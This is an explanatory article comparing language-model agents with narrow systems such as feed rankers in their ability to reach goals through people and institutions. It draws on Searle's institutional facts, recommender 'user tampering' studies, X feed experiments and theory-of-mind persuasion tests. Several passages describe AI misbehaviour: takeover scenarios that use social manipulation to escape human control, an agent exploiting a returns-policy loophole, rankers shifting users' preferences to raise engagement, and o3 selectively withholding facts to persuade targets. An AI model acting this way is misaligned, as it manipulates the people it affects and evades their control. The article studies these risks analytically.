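# Knowledge of people and institutions as a means of pursuing goals: language-model agents and narrow systems compared

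## What it means to reach a goal through people and institutions

An artificial agent can pursue a goal by acting on the world itself or by getting people and institutions to act, for example by persuading or hiring someone, using a legal rule, or trading in a market. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that language models, the systems behind chatbots, can use these methods because they have learned from human text how people, firms, courts and markets work. More specialised systems, such as the programs that rank posts in a social-media feed, also affect what people do, but on this view they do so without that knowledge. A low-stakes case helps to separate the effect of the knowledge from the effects of other factors.

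### A parcel across a city

Suppose an agent must get a parcel to an address on the far side of a city within the week. It could send a delivery robot, persuade a friend of its user who drives that way to take it, hire a courier, or use a shop's free-returns rule. For the last option, suppose the parcel holds a lamp bought from a chain of shops over a year ago, long past the refund period. The chain collects returns from any customer's door for free, takes them to whichever branch the customer names, and keeps whatever it cannot refund there for anyone who has the receipt number. The agent books a return to the branch nearest the addressee and sends the addressee the receipt number. The chain refuses the refund and shelves the lamp, and the addressee collects it.

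| Route | What the agent must know | What access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Send a robot | The map, the robot's range and load, how it copes with kerbs and stairs | A charged robot and a place to leave the parcel |
| Persuade a friend | Where the friend is going, which favours the friend finds reasonable, how to ask | A way to reach the friend, and the friend's trust |
| Hire a courier | What couriers charge, what they refuse to carry, what makes a booking valid | Money, and a means of payment that the courier accepts |
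| Use the returns rule | The text of the rule, which goods fall under it, what staff do with a return they cannot refund | A past purchase, a customer account, staff who apply the rule as written |

Using the robot requires knowledge of streets and batteries, while the other three routes require some knowledge of people or rules instead. Each of those three also requires something that knowledge can't supply, such as money or a friend's trust. Asking for help also carries a risk, because a friend who refuses still learns about the parcel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that some people are harder to persuade than others, so an attempt at persuasion may leak part of a plan.

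### Social means, direct means and learned levers

A social means is a route to a goal that depends on what other people or institutions do. An institution is a standing arrangement of rules and roles, such as a court, a firm or a market. A direct means needs no one else's decision or cooperation. For example, using a robot on the pavement is a direct means if nobody has to approve it, but if the city requires a permit, the plan also includes a social step. Most real plans probably mix the two.

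Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe causal influence diagrams, which make the distinction more exact. A causal influence diagram is a graph with nodes for an agent's decisions, the important features of its surroundings, and the quantity that its training rewards. The agent has an incentive to control a behaviour when a path leads from its decisions, through that behaviour, to the reward. In such a graph for the parcel, one path from decision to delivery passes through the friend's choice, while the robot's path passes through no human choice. Carroll and colleagues add that a system can have such an incentive without acting on it, perhaps because it had too little data, training or capacity to find the path.

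Under this definition, a social means need not be underhanded. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation among the modes of influence, and describes rational persuasion as generally ethically unproblematic. An assistant that gets its user to exercise by explaining the benefits for the heart uses a social means, as does a swindler. Hiring a courier is an exchange, which does not fit easily under any of the five labels.

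A narrow system is one that engineers train for a single task with a fixed set of outputs, such as a feed ranker or a pricing algorithm. A language-model agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps through tools such as email, a browser or a payment card. Both can influence people. Suppose a courier firm runs a dispatch program that sends riders one of three notifications and records whether they accept the job. After several thousand jobs, the program favours one notification on wet evenings because riders then accept more often. It has found a learned lever, which is a link between a system's output and a human response that the system discovers by trial and feedback and uses without representing why it holds. The notification may mention the tip, for example, but the program does not represent what the message says.

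A model of people is a representation of their beliefs, wants and habits that can be used to predict how they would respond to actions not yet tried on them. Psychologists study a closely related ability called "theory of mind". An agent with such a model can guess that a friend who had help with moving house last month will be glad to return the favour, even though nobody has yet asked this friend for one. The dispatch program cannot get the friend's help because it lacks both knowledge and access. It has no records of how friends answer requests, and it has no way to write to the friend. An email account would give it access without adding to its knowledge.

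### Institutional facts

To use the courier or the returns rule, an agent also has to know institutional facts. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) distinguishes these facts, which can exist only within human institutions, from brute facts, such as the fact that Mount Everest has snow near the summit. For example, it is an institutional fact that a certain piece of paper is a five-dollar bill. This is true because people accept a rule that makes it true, but it is not a matter of opinion, so a shopkeeper who thinks the bill is a bookmark is mistaken.

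The rules behind such facts make new activities possible as well as regulating them. "Drive on the right" regulates driving, which people could do before anyone made the rule, but without the rules of chess people would only be pushing bits of wood around a board. Searle calls rules of the chess sort constitutive and says that they characteristically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that X denotes the natural object, Y its institutional specification, and C the context in which the object has its function. For example, a particular line counts as the goal line during a game of football. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, a later exchange under the book's title, Smith and Searle say that Y adds to X some function or "deontic" power, meaning one that has to do with rights and duties.

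Many facts about the parcel have this form. A squiggle on a handheld screen (X) counts as proof of delivery (Y) under the courier's terms (C). A printed barcode counts as prepaid carriage under the chain's returns policy, but it isn't valid on another chain's van. Acts work the same way. *Constitutive Rules, Language, Ontology* cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that sending someone a piece of paper amounts to sending a bill only where the institution of buying and selling exists.

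Searle's example of a beer in a Paris café suggests that an agent could not learn such facts by inspecting the objects. No physical or chemical description can define "waiter", "restaurant" or "money", although every waiter and every coin is a physical thing. Much of what governs the scene is also not visible at the table. The waiter does not own the beer he brings. The customer owes only the listed price, even if he never sees the list. The owner holds a state licence and works under regulations that the customer knows nothing about. A camera above the table could record every movement without capturing any of these facts. Searle concludes that a description of overt behaviour leaves out the structures that make the behaviour possible.

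A patient observer would learn more than a single evening's film could show. She would notice that customers leave coins and that waiters pick them up. But watching shows only how people have treated the cases that came up, and a rule also covers cases that have not. The chain's policy already determines what happens to a lamp returned after thirteen months, even if nobody has tried to return one that late. Without trying it, a person can learn the policy only by reading it or asking somebody who knows. In this sense, institutional facts have to come from language or instruction.

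The point is weaker for unwritten institutions. Searle describes children who grow up taking money and houses for granted, without reflecting on what makes them money and houses. Tieffenbach reports that the philosopher Colin McGinn questions whether people need to say aloud that something is money, asking why it isn't enough that everyone regards it and uses it as money. If McGinn is right, some institutions can exist with few words, and a newcomer might learn them by taking part, though this hardly applies to contracts, statutes and returns policies.

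The formula also explains how the lamp got across the city. Searle notes that one cannot freely swap equivalent terms inside it. Certain printed bills count as money in the United States, but even if money is the root of all evil, it does not follow that those bills count as the root of all evil there, because people accept them only as money. The chain likewise accepted the lamp only as a return, although the return was also a free ride across town. A loophole is an action that satisfies the text of a rule but defeats its purpose, and this one depended on the difference between these two descriptions of the same act. To find it, the agent had to know what staff accept under the rule and notice what else would be true of the thing they accept.

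### The argument in four premises

In these terms the claim about language models comes to four premises, the last of which is supposed to follow from the others.

1. Agents can reach many goals through what others do.
2. Choosing such a route deliberately, in a new situation, requires a model of how people or institutions respond.
3. Language models acquire such models broadly, from human text, whereas narrow systems learn only links between their outputs and a measured response.
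4. So language-model agents have means that narrow systems lack.

Premise 2 needs the words "deliberately" and "new". Without them, it would deny that the dispatch program gets riders to accept jobs, which the program does. Carroll and colleagues report a definition by Hal Ashton that could make "deliberately" precise: a system intends a result if it had alternative actions, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action causes the result, and benefits from it. An agent that writes to the friend could have used the robot instead, can check whether the parcel arrived, and benefits if it did. Only the remaining condition, foresight, requires a model of people. Carroll and colleagues warn that researchers do not agree on how to tell whether a system reasons or plans in this way, and that the world models of language models, like those of many systems trained on reward, are often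 implicit and hard to access. The difficulty therefore affects both sides of the comparison in premise 3.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that language-model agents have enough access and standing, or can borrow them from the people they work for. Premise 2 makes a model necessary for choosing a route deliberately, but not sufficient for following it. The access column of the table lists other things an agent needs, such as money and accounts. An agent also needs standing, which is the recognised capacity to hold a role, own property, sign a contract or be trusted in a community. A program might know all of contract law and still have no power to sign a contract. The conclusion also covers only the range of routes open to a system, not how strongly the system moves people along any one of them. A feed ranker with one means of influence and a billion users could still have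 a larger effect than a language-model agent.

### Who has argued the parts

None of the works that bear on the claim states all four premises. The argument combines parts that different writers supplied, mostly while writing about dangers.

The best-known treatment of social skill as a source of power for AI is Nick Bostrom's, in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists his six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and encourage the courses of action it wants. Economic productivity, which means making money to spend on the takeover, also depends on other people, because they have to pay the AI. Bostrom counts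 an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Premise 1 requires far less, and the parcel example needs only about as much social skill as a teenager has. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, had already lowered the threshold. He warned that too much attention to superintelligence could lead people to overlook a "dumb" general AI that nevertheless had the few capabilities that matter, and he included social manipulation among the candidates.

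The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading group quotes, objected to Bostrom's starting assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compared a supercomputer's relation to a man with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. The four premises are narrower than the assumption Davis disputed, since they concern which knowledge makes which route available rather than whether intelligence in general brings power.

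*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that even a very capable system would need people, because it would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. In the paper's example, a rogue AI persuades a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages, which is as much a trade as persuasion. The paper also lists greater knowledge as only one possible source of an AI's persuasive advantage, alongside better reasoning, stronger manipulation skills and a willingness to ignore ethical limits. An AI could therefore be more persuasive than people for reasons that have little to do with premise 2.

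*Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) makes a claim similar to premise 2 but stronger. Building on Steve Omohundro's work on subgoals that would serve almost any final goal, it counts advanced psychological modelling among the capabilities that highly capable systems would be motivated to develop. Premise 2 is only that a system would need such a model for certain choices, and it includes no prediction about what the system would want.

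Carroll and colleagues observe that language models trained on internet text seem to learn persuasive and manipulative behaviour, and that a system trained on clicks or watch time can gain by manipulating its users. These observations correspond to the two halves of premise 3. Carroll and colleagues present them as two reasons for the same worry, whereas premise 3 goes further by contrasting them.

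In his talk *AI and the Future of Humanity*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls mastery of language "the master key" to human institutions, from banks to temples, because people use language even to give their bank instructions. His essay for The Economist contrasts this with older fears of machines that use physical means to kill, enslave or replace people, which is roughly the distinction between social and direct means. Searle's theory gives the metaphor some support. *Human Social Reality and Language* notes that certain utterances count as making a promise, much as a ball kicked into a net counts as a goal. A system that produces only text can therefore produce the words that many institutions treat as promises or other official acts. Whether its text counts as such an act depends on the context, including who is speaking and with what authority. For example, "we accept your offer"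 can bind a company when a director sends it, but ordinarily binds nobody when a stranger does.

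## How recommender systems influence people through engagement signals

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each user of a platform sees. Engineers train them on engagement signals, which are recorded reactions such as clicks, replies or watch time. These systems are narrow and reach a very large number of people. The feed ranker, which orders the posts in a social-media feed, is a good case for studying how much a system can influence people using only what it has learned from these signals.

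### How a feed ranker works

Platforms rank posts because nobody can read them all. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that Twitter, now X, has about 42 million daily users and 400 million new posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. A typical ranker chooses which posts to show in a loop of five steps.

1. The platform discards clearly illegal posts and picks a set of candidates from the rest, for example recent posts from accounts that the user follows.
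2. A trained model predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate, reply to it, share it and so on.
3. The system combines these predictions into one score per post and puts the highest scores at the top of the feed.
4. The platform logs what the user does with each post.
5. Engineers, or an automatic process, retrain the model on the log.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten types of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Somebody has to decide how much weight each type gets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite.

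Suppose a ranker uses only favourites and replies, and gives a reply 27 times the weight of a favourite. A photo of a friend's garden has a 10% chance of a favourite and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.127. A sneering remark about the user's political party has a 2% chance of a favourite and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29. The remark ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to favourite the photo. The ranker relies on a learned link between sneering and replies, even though its formula has no term for anger or politics.

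### Why a longer horizon changes the best choice

A ranker can also increase engagement by changing what the user will react to later. Suppose it has only two items. The probability that the user clicks the neutral item is always 0.5. The probability for the extreme item is 0.3 at first, but each showing has a 0.5 chance of permanently raising it to 0.8.

Over one step, the neutral item yields more expected clicks than the extreme item, 0.5 compared with 0.3. Over ten steps, the neutral item yields 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks. For the extreme item, the chance that the user has not yet moved before step *t* is 0.5^(*t*−1), so the chance of a click at that step is 0.8 − 0.5^*t*. The sum over ten steps is 8 − (1 − 0.5^10), or about 7.0 expected clicks.

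| Showing | Chance of a click on the extreme item | Expected clicks so far, extreme item | Expected clicks so far, neutral item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 7.00 | 5.00 |

The extreme item is ahead from the third showing onward. A ranker that adds up clicks over ten steps can learn this by trying both sequences on many users and comparing the totals. It needs no concept of a belief or a person. The user's "state" can be just a count of how often the item has appeared in that user's feed.

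A ranker that counts only the next click would start with the neutral item. But if its log includes users whom earlier showings have already moved to the new state, it will predict a click rate of 0.8 for them and continue showing them the extreme item. It can therefore keep people in the new state even though its objective does not reward moving them there.

The causal influence diagrams from the parcel example make this difference exact. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses them to identify which features of its surroundings an agent can have an incentive to observe and which to control. An incentive to control a feature is called an instrumental control incentive, and it appears in the diagram as a path from decision to reward through that feature. In Carroll and colleagues' diagram of a recommender, the posts shown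 now affect both current clicks and the user's later state, which affects later clicks.

In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) distinguish the variables that an agent has an incentive to respond to from those it has an incentive to control. A ranker that shows boats to people who like boats is only responding, which is all that ordinary personalisation requires. If engineers train the system on the sum of all clicks, it also has an instrumental control incentive over the user's later state, because that state affects later clicks. If they train it on the current click alone, later clicks don't count towards the objective and the incentive is gone. The posts change the user in either case.

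The arrows in the diagram have to stand for real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that fit the same probabilities, but in each pair only the diagram with the true causal structure gets the incentives right. This is a practical problem for anyone studying feeds. If a log shows that people who saw extreme posts click on extreme posts, the posts may have changed them, or the ranker may have picked those posts because of tastes they already had. Researchers can't tell which from the log alone.

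### What simulated users show

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh tested a recommender with a longer horizon on simulated users. They trained it with standard Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will bring in the long run. The recommender learned to make recommendations that shifted the simulated users' preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this "user tampering" and argue that the remedies for similar problems, in which a system interferes with the source of its own reward, do not work against it.

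*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) shows how such a system can look successful when it is judged by preferences that it has itself produced. The paper compares an ordinary recommender with one that is penalised for shifting its users' preferences. In one comparison, the ordinary recommender scored 7.49 and the penalised one 5.28, judged by the preferences users had when they saw each item. Judged by the preferences users had started with, the ordinary recommender scored −0.08 and the penalised one 6.21.

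Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give reasons to think that avoiding these problems by keeping the horizon short is harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives, caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, if engineers judge a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can score better by getting better at prediction or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. It might change people's interests or drive the less predictable people away.

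Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* to a learner if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner does it. A short horizon hides the incentive without removing it, and other features of training can reveal it.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round, so a learner trained only on the present reward should defect, and simple learners did. They then added an outer loop of training, which at regular intervals replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated, although each still optimised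 only its present reward, because the outer loop had favoured those whose earlier moves happened to raise their later rewards. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with no weight on the future kept cooperating in three runs out of five, because the learner's current move was correlated with its previous one and it attributed the reward to the wrong move.

The same outer loop had a similar effect on a simulated news site, where every article shown raised the user's interest in its topic and satisfied users came back more often. Krueger and colleagues had built the site so that interests would drift even without the outer loop, but with it the recommenders became accurate sooner and their users' interests drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, the extra drift appeared only above 60%, so only a fairly competent recommender produced it. Rotating the learners between copies of the environment,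 so that none could benefit from its own preparations, had worked as a remedy in the prisoner's dilemma but failed on the news site.

Real platforms also have an outer loop of retraining and tuning, which Carroll and colleagues suggest could push a short-horizon ranker towards whatever long-term strategies most increase profits. They also observed in 2023 that several platforms, including YouTube and Meta, seemed to be considering training directly on long-term measures, and that one original motive was to reduce clickbait. But all of these simulated users had changeable tastes because a programmer designed them that way. The simulations therefore show that ordinary training methods can learn to shift users' tastes if those tastes can be shifted, but not how much real people's tastes change.

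### Russell's claim about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell claims in *Human Compatible* that real recommender systems already change their users. He says an algorithm that maximises clicks does better by making users' clicks easier to predict than by just presenting items they like to click on. People with more extreme political views are more predictable, he adds, so the algorithm moves people towards extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

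This describes an incentive close to the one in the ten-step example. For it to also describe what has happened, posts would have to move people's tastes substantially, and the gain from moving them would have to be large enough for the training to detect. The second condition is hard to meet because matching posts to people's current tastes brings a quick, measurable gain, whereas the gain from changing someone's politics comes later, is probably small, and is mixed up with everything else that affects what that person clicks on. A recommender can also raise future clicks without changing what anybody wants, by introducing people to a channel they had not heard of.

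The usual evidence, that feeds contain a lot of extreme and angry material, has other explanations. Milli and colleagues recount that researchers suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. Carroll and colleagues think the spread of angry posts and clickbait is plausibly due in part to incentives within a single step. The sneering remark rose to the top of the feed this way, without the user changing.

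### Experiments on real feeds

Milli and colleagues tried to separate the effect of Twitter's ranker from users' own choices. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the ten tweets the ranker would have shown first and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which set each came from. The ranker's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

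When Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted to see such tweets, the ranker's selection scored slightly higher overall than the chronological list, by 0.06, but its political tweets scored 0.18 lower than the list's. So the ranker was not just showing people the political tweets they would have asked for. People rated each tweet immediately after seeing it, so the ratings don't measure lasting changes.

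Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap among 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. People's stated values correlated positively (0.30) with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, and negatively (−0.15) with the values that the ranker promoted. Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain the gap, because people mostly favourite and repost what they agree with but also reply to things in order to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X weights them heavily, so a user who argues with a post may be shown more posts like it. They say that nobody has yet tested this loop causally. If it exists, the ranker has learned to promote posts that draw replies from a user, even when a human reader would see at once that the user was objecting.

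In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether feeds change people by using a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 consenting Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days without any change, the extension spent a week pushing hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserting extra ones for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

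Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to at least three years of the long-run change in American attitudes. Northeastern University reported in 2025 that the shift in the published version was about two points in either direction. Anger while reading fell by about five points on a similar scale among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about five among those who saw more, but the effects on emotions had faded by the final survey.

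The most relevant result for Russell's claim is that neither change had a significant effect on reposts, favourites or time spent on X. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A larger study might find a small difference. On these figures, though, an engagement log would contain almost no sign that a user had grown colder towards the other party, so a ranker trained on it could hardly learn to cause that change. If real feeds do make users colder towards the other party, this is more likely a by-product of promoting political posts than a way of getting clicks that the system learned.

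In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the platform's own algorithm instead of one designed by researchers. In 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who were switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it did not change any of these opinions. Neither switch had a detectable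 effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what users did while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm held 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. This resembles the moved state in the ten-step example, except that much of the state is stored in the list of accounts a person follows rather than in their head.

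The explanation would also account for an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. The explanation is not certain, because people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may differ from the rest in ways nobody measured. The results also cover only one platform in one summer, and the shift in opinion seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

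Ranking modestly changes some opinions and whom people follow, which supports part of what Russell says. But none of these studies measured whether users became easier to predict, and the one that tested how a platform's real algorithm affects people's attitudes found no rise in hostility between the parties. There is little evidence so far that any ranker has made its users more extreme *because* extreme users are more predictable.

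### Whether a ranker already has a model of people

Rankers may seem to have a model of people, since they predict what people will do. Most of them represent each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts to predict that user's reactions. In a simple version, each item also has its own list, and the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get a score. If Ana's list is (0.9, −0.2) and the list for a video on boat repair is (1.0, 0.5), the score is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. A real list may have hundreds of entries, and nobody has to decide what any of them stands for.

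The objection is partly right. Ana's embedding encodes which items she has reacted to and which other users react as she does, so it can be used to predict her reaction to a video she has never seen, often accurately. A model of people, as defined earlier, predicts their responses to actions not yet tried on them, and an embedding does this when the action is showing someone a post or video.

The system cannot predict Ana's behaviour in situations that its training data doesn't cover, such as whether she would lend her van to a neighbour who asked politely, or whether she would still watch the video if she learned that a boatyard had paid for it. The log doesn't record requests or things Ana finds out, so the system cannot learn from it how she would respond to them. The embedding also doesn't contain her reasons. If Ana replies to political posts out of delight and Ben replies to the same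 posts out of fury, the system will treat the two alike unless their other recorded reactions differ.

It is uncertain what large rankers represent internally. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may use different concepts from people, so its planning might influence someone's mind without looking like planning to do so. They mention agents that were trained only to play a game but whose internal activity turned out to track concepts such as the status of a flag. A ranker might likewise contain something that tracks a user's mood, but it could use this only to change the order of posts.

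### Fixed outputs and repeated trials

That restriction to a fixed set of outputs is the first of two limits on learned levers. A feed ranker orders posts and a pricing algorithm sets prices, and neither can write a letter or ask a favour, however useful that would be for its objective. This limits rankers less than it seems to, because people keep adding new posts. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranker changes what users produce by rewarding some kinds of content. It can get thousands of people to write angrier posts without asking any of them, but it can only promote such a post after somebody has written it.

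The second limit is that a system needs many trials to find what influences people. Suppose that one wording of a notification gets a click 50% of the time and another gets one 55% of the time. A system needs to show each wording about 1,600 times to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. A large platform can easily run that many trials, since 42 million people who each read a few hundred posts a day provide around ten billion trials daily. The system can also pool data from users who have reacted alike, so the trials need not all involve the same person.

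Founding a company does not provide such a supply of feedback. A founder usually chooses a partner, a legal form and a first investor only once, and may wait years to find out whether the choices were good. By then, both the market and the founder have changed. A system that learned only by trying things and counting the results would have to found a great many companies, most of which would fail, before it had enough results to learn from. A narrow system may well do better than the founder at tasks that repeat, such as wording an advertisement or pricing a subscription. To choose a partner, however, the founder has to rely on what other people have written or said about partnerships, and on some idea of what the prospective partner wants.

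## What counts as knowing how people think

A founder who guesses what a prospective partner wants is using theory of mind, the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of their beliefs, wants and feelings. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides this ability into parts that a system might have separately. An associative theory of mind predicts behaviour from cues that usually accompany it. A causal theory of mind treats beliefs and wants as causes of behaviour. A planning theory of mind uses that causal understanding to plan what to ask and tell someone.

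In the parcel example, someone with only an associative theory of mind knows that people who have just had help moving house usually return the favour, so they expect the friend to agree. Someone with a causal theory knows that the friend would agree out of gratitude. If the helpers dropped the friend's piano, the friend has still had help but probably isn't grateful, so the two people would make different predictions. Someone with a planning theory of mind would ask how the move went before deciding whether to mention the favour.

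Three tests help to separate a model of people from a learned lever:

- **Prediction:** the system can tell how someone will respond.
- **Intervention:** it can choose an action that brings about a particular response, and can find out whatever it needs to know in order to choose.
- **Transfer:** it can do these things for a person or a setting that it has never tried.

The courier firm's dispatch program predicts which of its three notifications riders will accept and picks the best one, so it passes the test of prediction and part of the test of intervention. It fails the test of transfer because it can't predict what would win over a landlord. A feed ranker does a little better, since its predictions carry over to new videos, though not to requests or gifts. Transfer is a matter of degree, and it is the test on which a lever and a model differ most.

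### Why passing the false-belief task proves little

The best-known test of prediction is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the marble to a box while she is away. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket seems to be reasoning from Sally's belief rather than the marble's real position. But Moore and colleagues point out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the same answer without attributing any belief to Sally. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) add that the child only watches Sally, whereas people mostly use theory of mind while dealing with each other.

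Early studies found that language models did well on written versions of this task. As the 2025 paper recounts, Ullman (2023) and Shapira and colleagues (2024) then found that slight changes to the story made accuracy drop sharply. For example, if the box is made of glass, Sally will see the marble as soon as she walks in, but a system that has only learned how the story usually goes will still answer "the basket". The models in those studies have long since been replaced, so the results are little evidence about current systems. But the test still has the weakness they exposed, which is that a system can pass the usual version just by having learned how the story goes.

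*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in questions that look much harder, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, that one event settles the question. The paper therefore calculates a question's *effective order* by taking the question one name at a time (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on), finding the latest event that settles each stage, and counting the different events. Of the 120 fourth-order questions in the existing Hi-ToM benchmark, only three had an effective order of four.

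They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, answering directly, fell from 92% on first-order questions to 32.5% on fourth-order ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16%. People also did badly, answering about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions combined correctly, but they could not reread the stories.

Much of the difficulty may be keeping track of who has seen what. In a study by You and colleagues, the models were also tested on writing down only this information, while an ordinary program looked up the answer. GPT-6 Sol then scored 76% on fourth-order questions about narratives, compared with 42% when it reasoned step by step in words. An agent that can run programs might be able to use this method on its own.

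### The MindGames experiments

Moore and colleagues designed a game called MindGames to test intervention. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example three policies on language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, including four that the target doesn't know.

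Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes faster development, more safety and more trust. Each increase the target knows about adds a point to a proposal's score, and each decrease takes one away. At the start, the target knows that C speeds up development. It is missing four facts: A speeds up development, C reduces safety, B speeds up development, and B raises trust.

| Proposal | Score at the start | After the missing facts about A and C | After all four missing facts |
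|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader has to disclose the facts about A and C and keep quiet about B. If it discloses only one of the two useful facts, the result is a tie and the target keeps its earlier choice. A target who disliked fast development would need to hear different facts, so the persuader has to know both what the target knows and what the target values.

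In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the highest-scoring proposal. It believed every disclosure and truthfully answered questions about what it knew and valued, but it never volunteered anything, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuader could see the bot's knowledge and values on the screen in the *revealed* condition but had to ask about them in the *hidden* condition.

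Guessing rarely wins this game. Two of the nine facts help the persuader, two do harm and five make no difference. If a persuader discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The first factor is the chance of never disclosing a harmful fact, and the bracketed term is the chance that both helpful facts come up among the remaining seven. The product is highest at *n* = 6, where it is about 7.5%. Moore and colleagues set the chance level at a more generous 10% in the first experiment.

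The persuaders were people and o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. In the table, "questions" is the average number per game of questions about what the target knew or valued, and "facts" is the average number per game of disclosures about the proposals.

| Target | Condition | o3: success | People: success | o3: questions, facts | People: questions, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
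| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | 4.7, 5.3 | 6.1, 2.5 |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | 3.3, 4.0 | 3.4, 2.4 |
| Person in a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.4, 4.4 | 1.6, 1.9 |
| Person in a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 2.2, 3.7 | 1.4, 1.7 |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.6, 5.1 | 1.3, 2.6 |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 1.1, 4.9 | 1.3, 1.8 |

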